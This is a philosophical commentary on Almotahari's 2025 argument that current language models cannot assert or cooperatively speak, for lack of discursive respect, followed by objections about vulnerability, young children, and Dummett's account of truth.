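For Frege, an assertion makes a judgement known. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current language models can't assert anything. He uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech whose purpose is to pass on knowledge by giving one's word. His argument also depends on *discursive respect*, a disposition to take proper account of what one's partner wants from a conversation and to act accordingly:

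1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Current language models can't have it.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. This requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So current language models can't assert.

Almotahari supports the second premise by considering what people owe chatbots. If someone asks a stranger at a station whether he needs help and then walks off while he is answering, the stranger has a right to complain. Respect in a shared activity calls for respect in return, because otherwise one party takes advantage of the other. But a user who closes the window while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it some respect too, so Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has none.

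Almotahari's argument is weakest where it moves from what users owe a chatbot to what the chatbot lacks. He suggests that people owe chatbots nothing because chatbots can't suffer the harm that disrespect causes. But his definition of discursive respect mentions only a disposition to take account of the other party's goal, and a system that can't be harmed might have that disposition. He replies that nothing counts as discursive respect, or as a substitute for it, unless it creates an obligation to respond in kind. That makes vulnerability a condition for assertion, which needs more support, since a person who couldn't be hurt by rudeness could presumably still tell someone the time and give their word that it was right.

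Almotahari considers several other replies:

- **The airport loudspeaker.** Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. He answers that they don't learn it in the same way, because the employee cooperates with them and the computer does not.
- **Reliability.** A sufficiently accurate chatbot could give people knowledge without respecting them. He agrees, but compares this to reading a clock or to the way monkeys' calls inform other monkeys.
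- **Young children.** They seem to assert things before they can cooperate in the required sense. He says that they do so only in the everyday sense of the word.

The reply about children makes the conclusion less surprising. If a three-year-old who says "The key is in the chest" hasn't asserted it in the technical sense, then a chatbot's failure to assert doesn't show that it lacks anything a three-year-old has. The reply is also a problem for Almotahari's objection to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models' words refer. He holds that membership in a community of speakers makes cooperative speech possible, and concludes that language models are not members. But young children use names successfully, so either they are already members or reference doesn't require membership.

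Almotahari also uses the argument to question whether models know what sentences mean. Following Michael Dummett, he compares truth to winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not fully understand winning. Likewise, someone who understands truth knows that speakers should aim to assert only what is true. Almotahari argues that models lack this practical knowledge because they lack discursive respect, and asks how they could then know what a sentence means. But a person can know how to be honest without caring to be. A habitual liar has to understand truth to avoid telling it, so indifference to an audience doesn't show ignorance of what truth is for.

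A machine might also make judgements without asserting them. Almotahari allows that language models may have many propositional attitudes, including knowledge about the world. The planner makes no statements to anyone, so asking whether it respects a listener is no way to settle whether it judges that it is on square 4.
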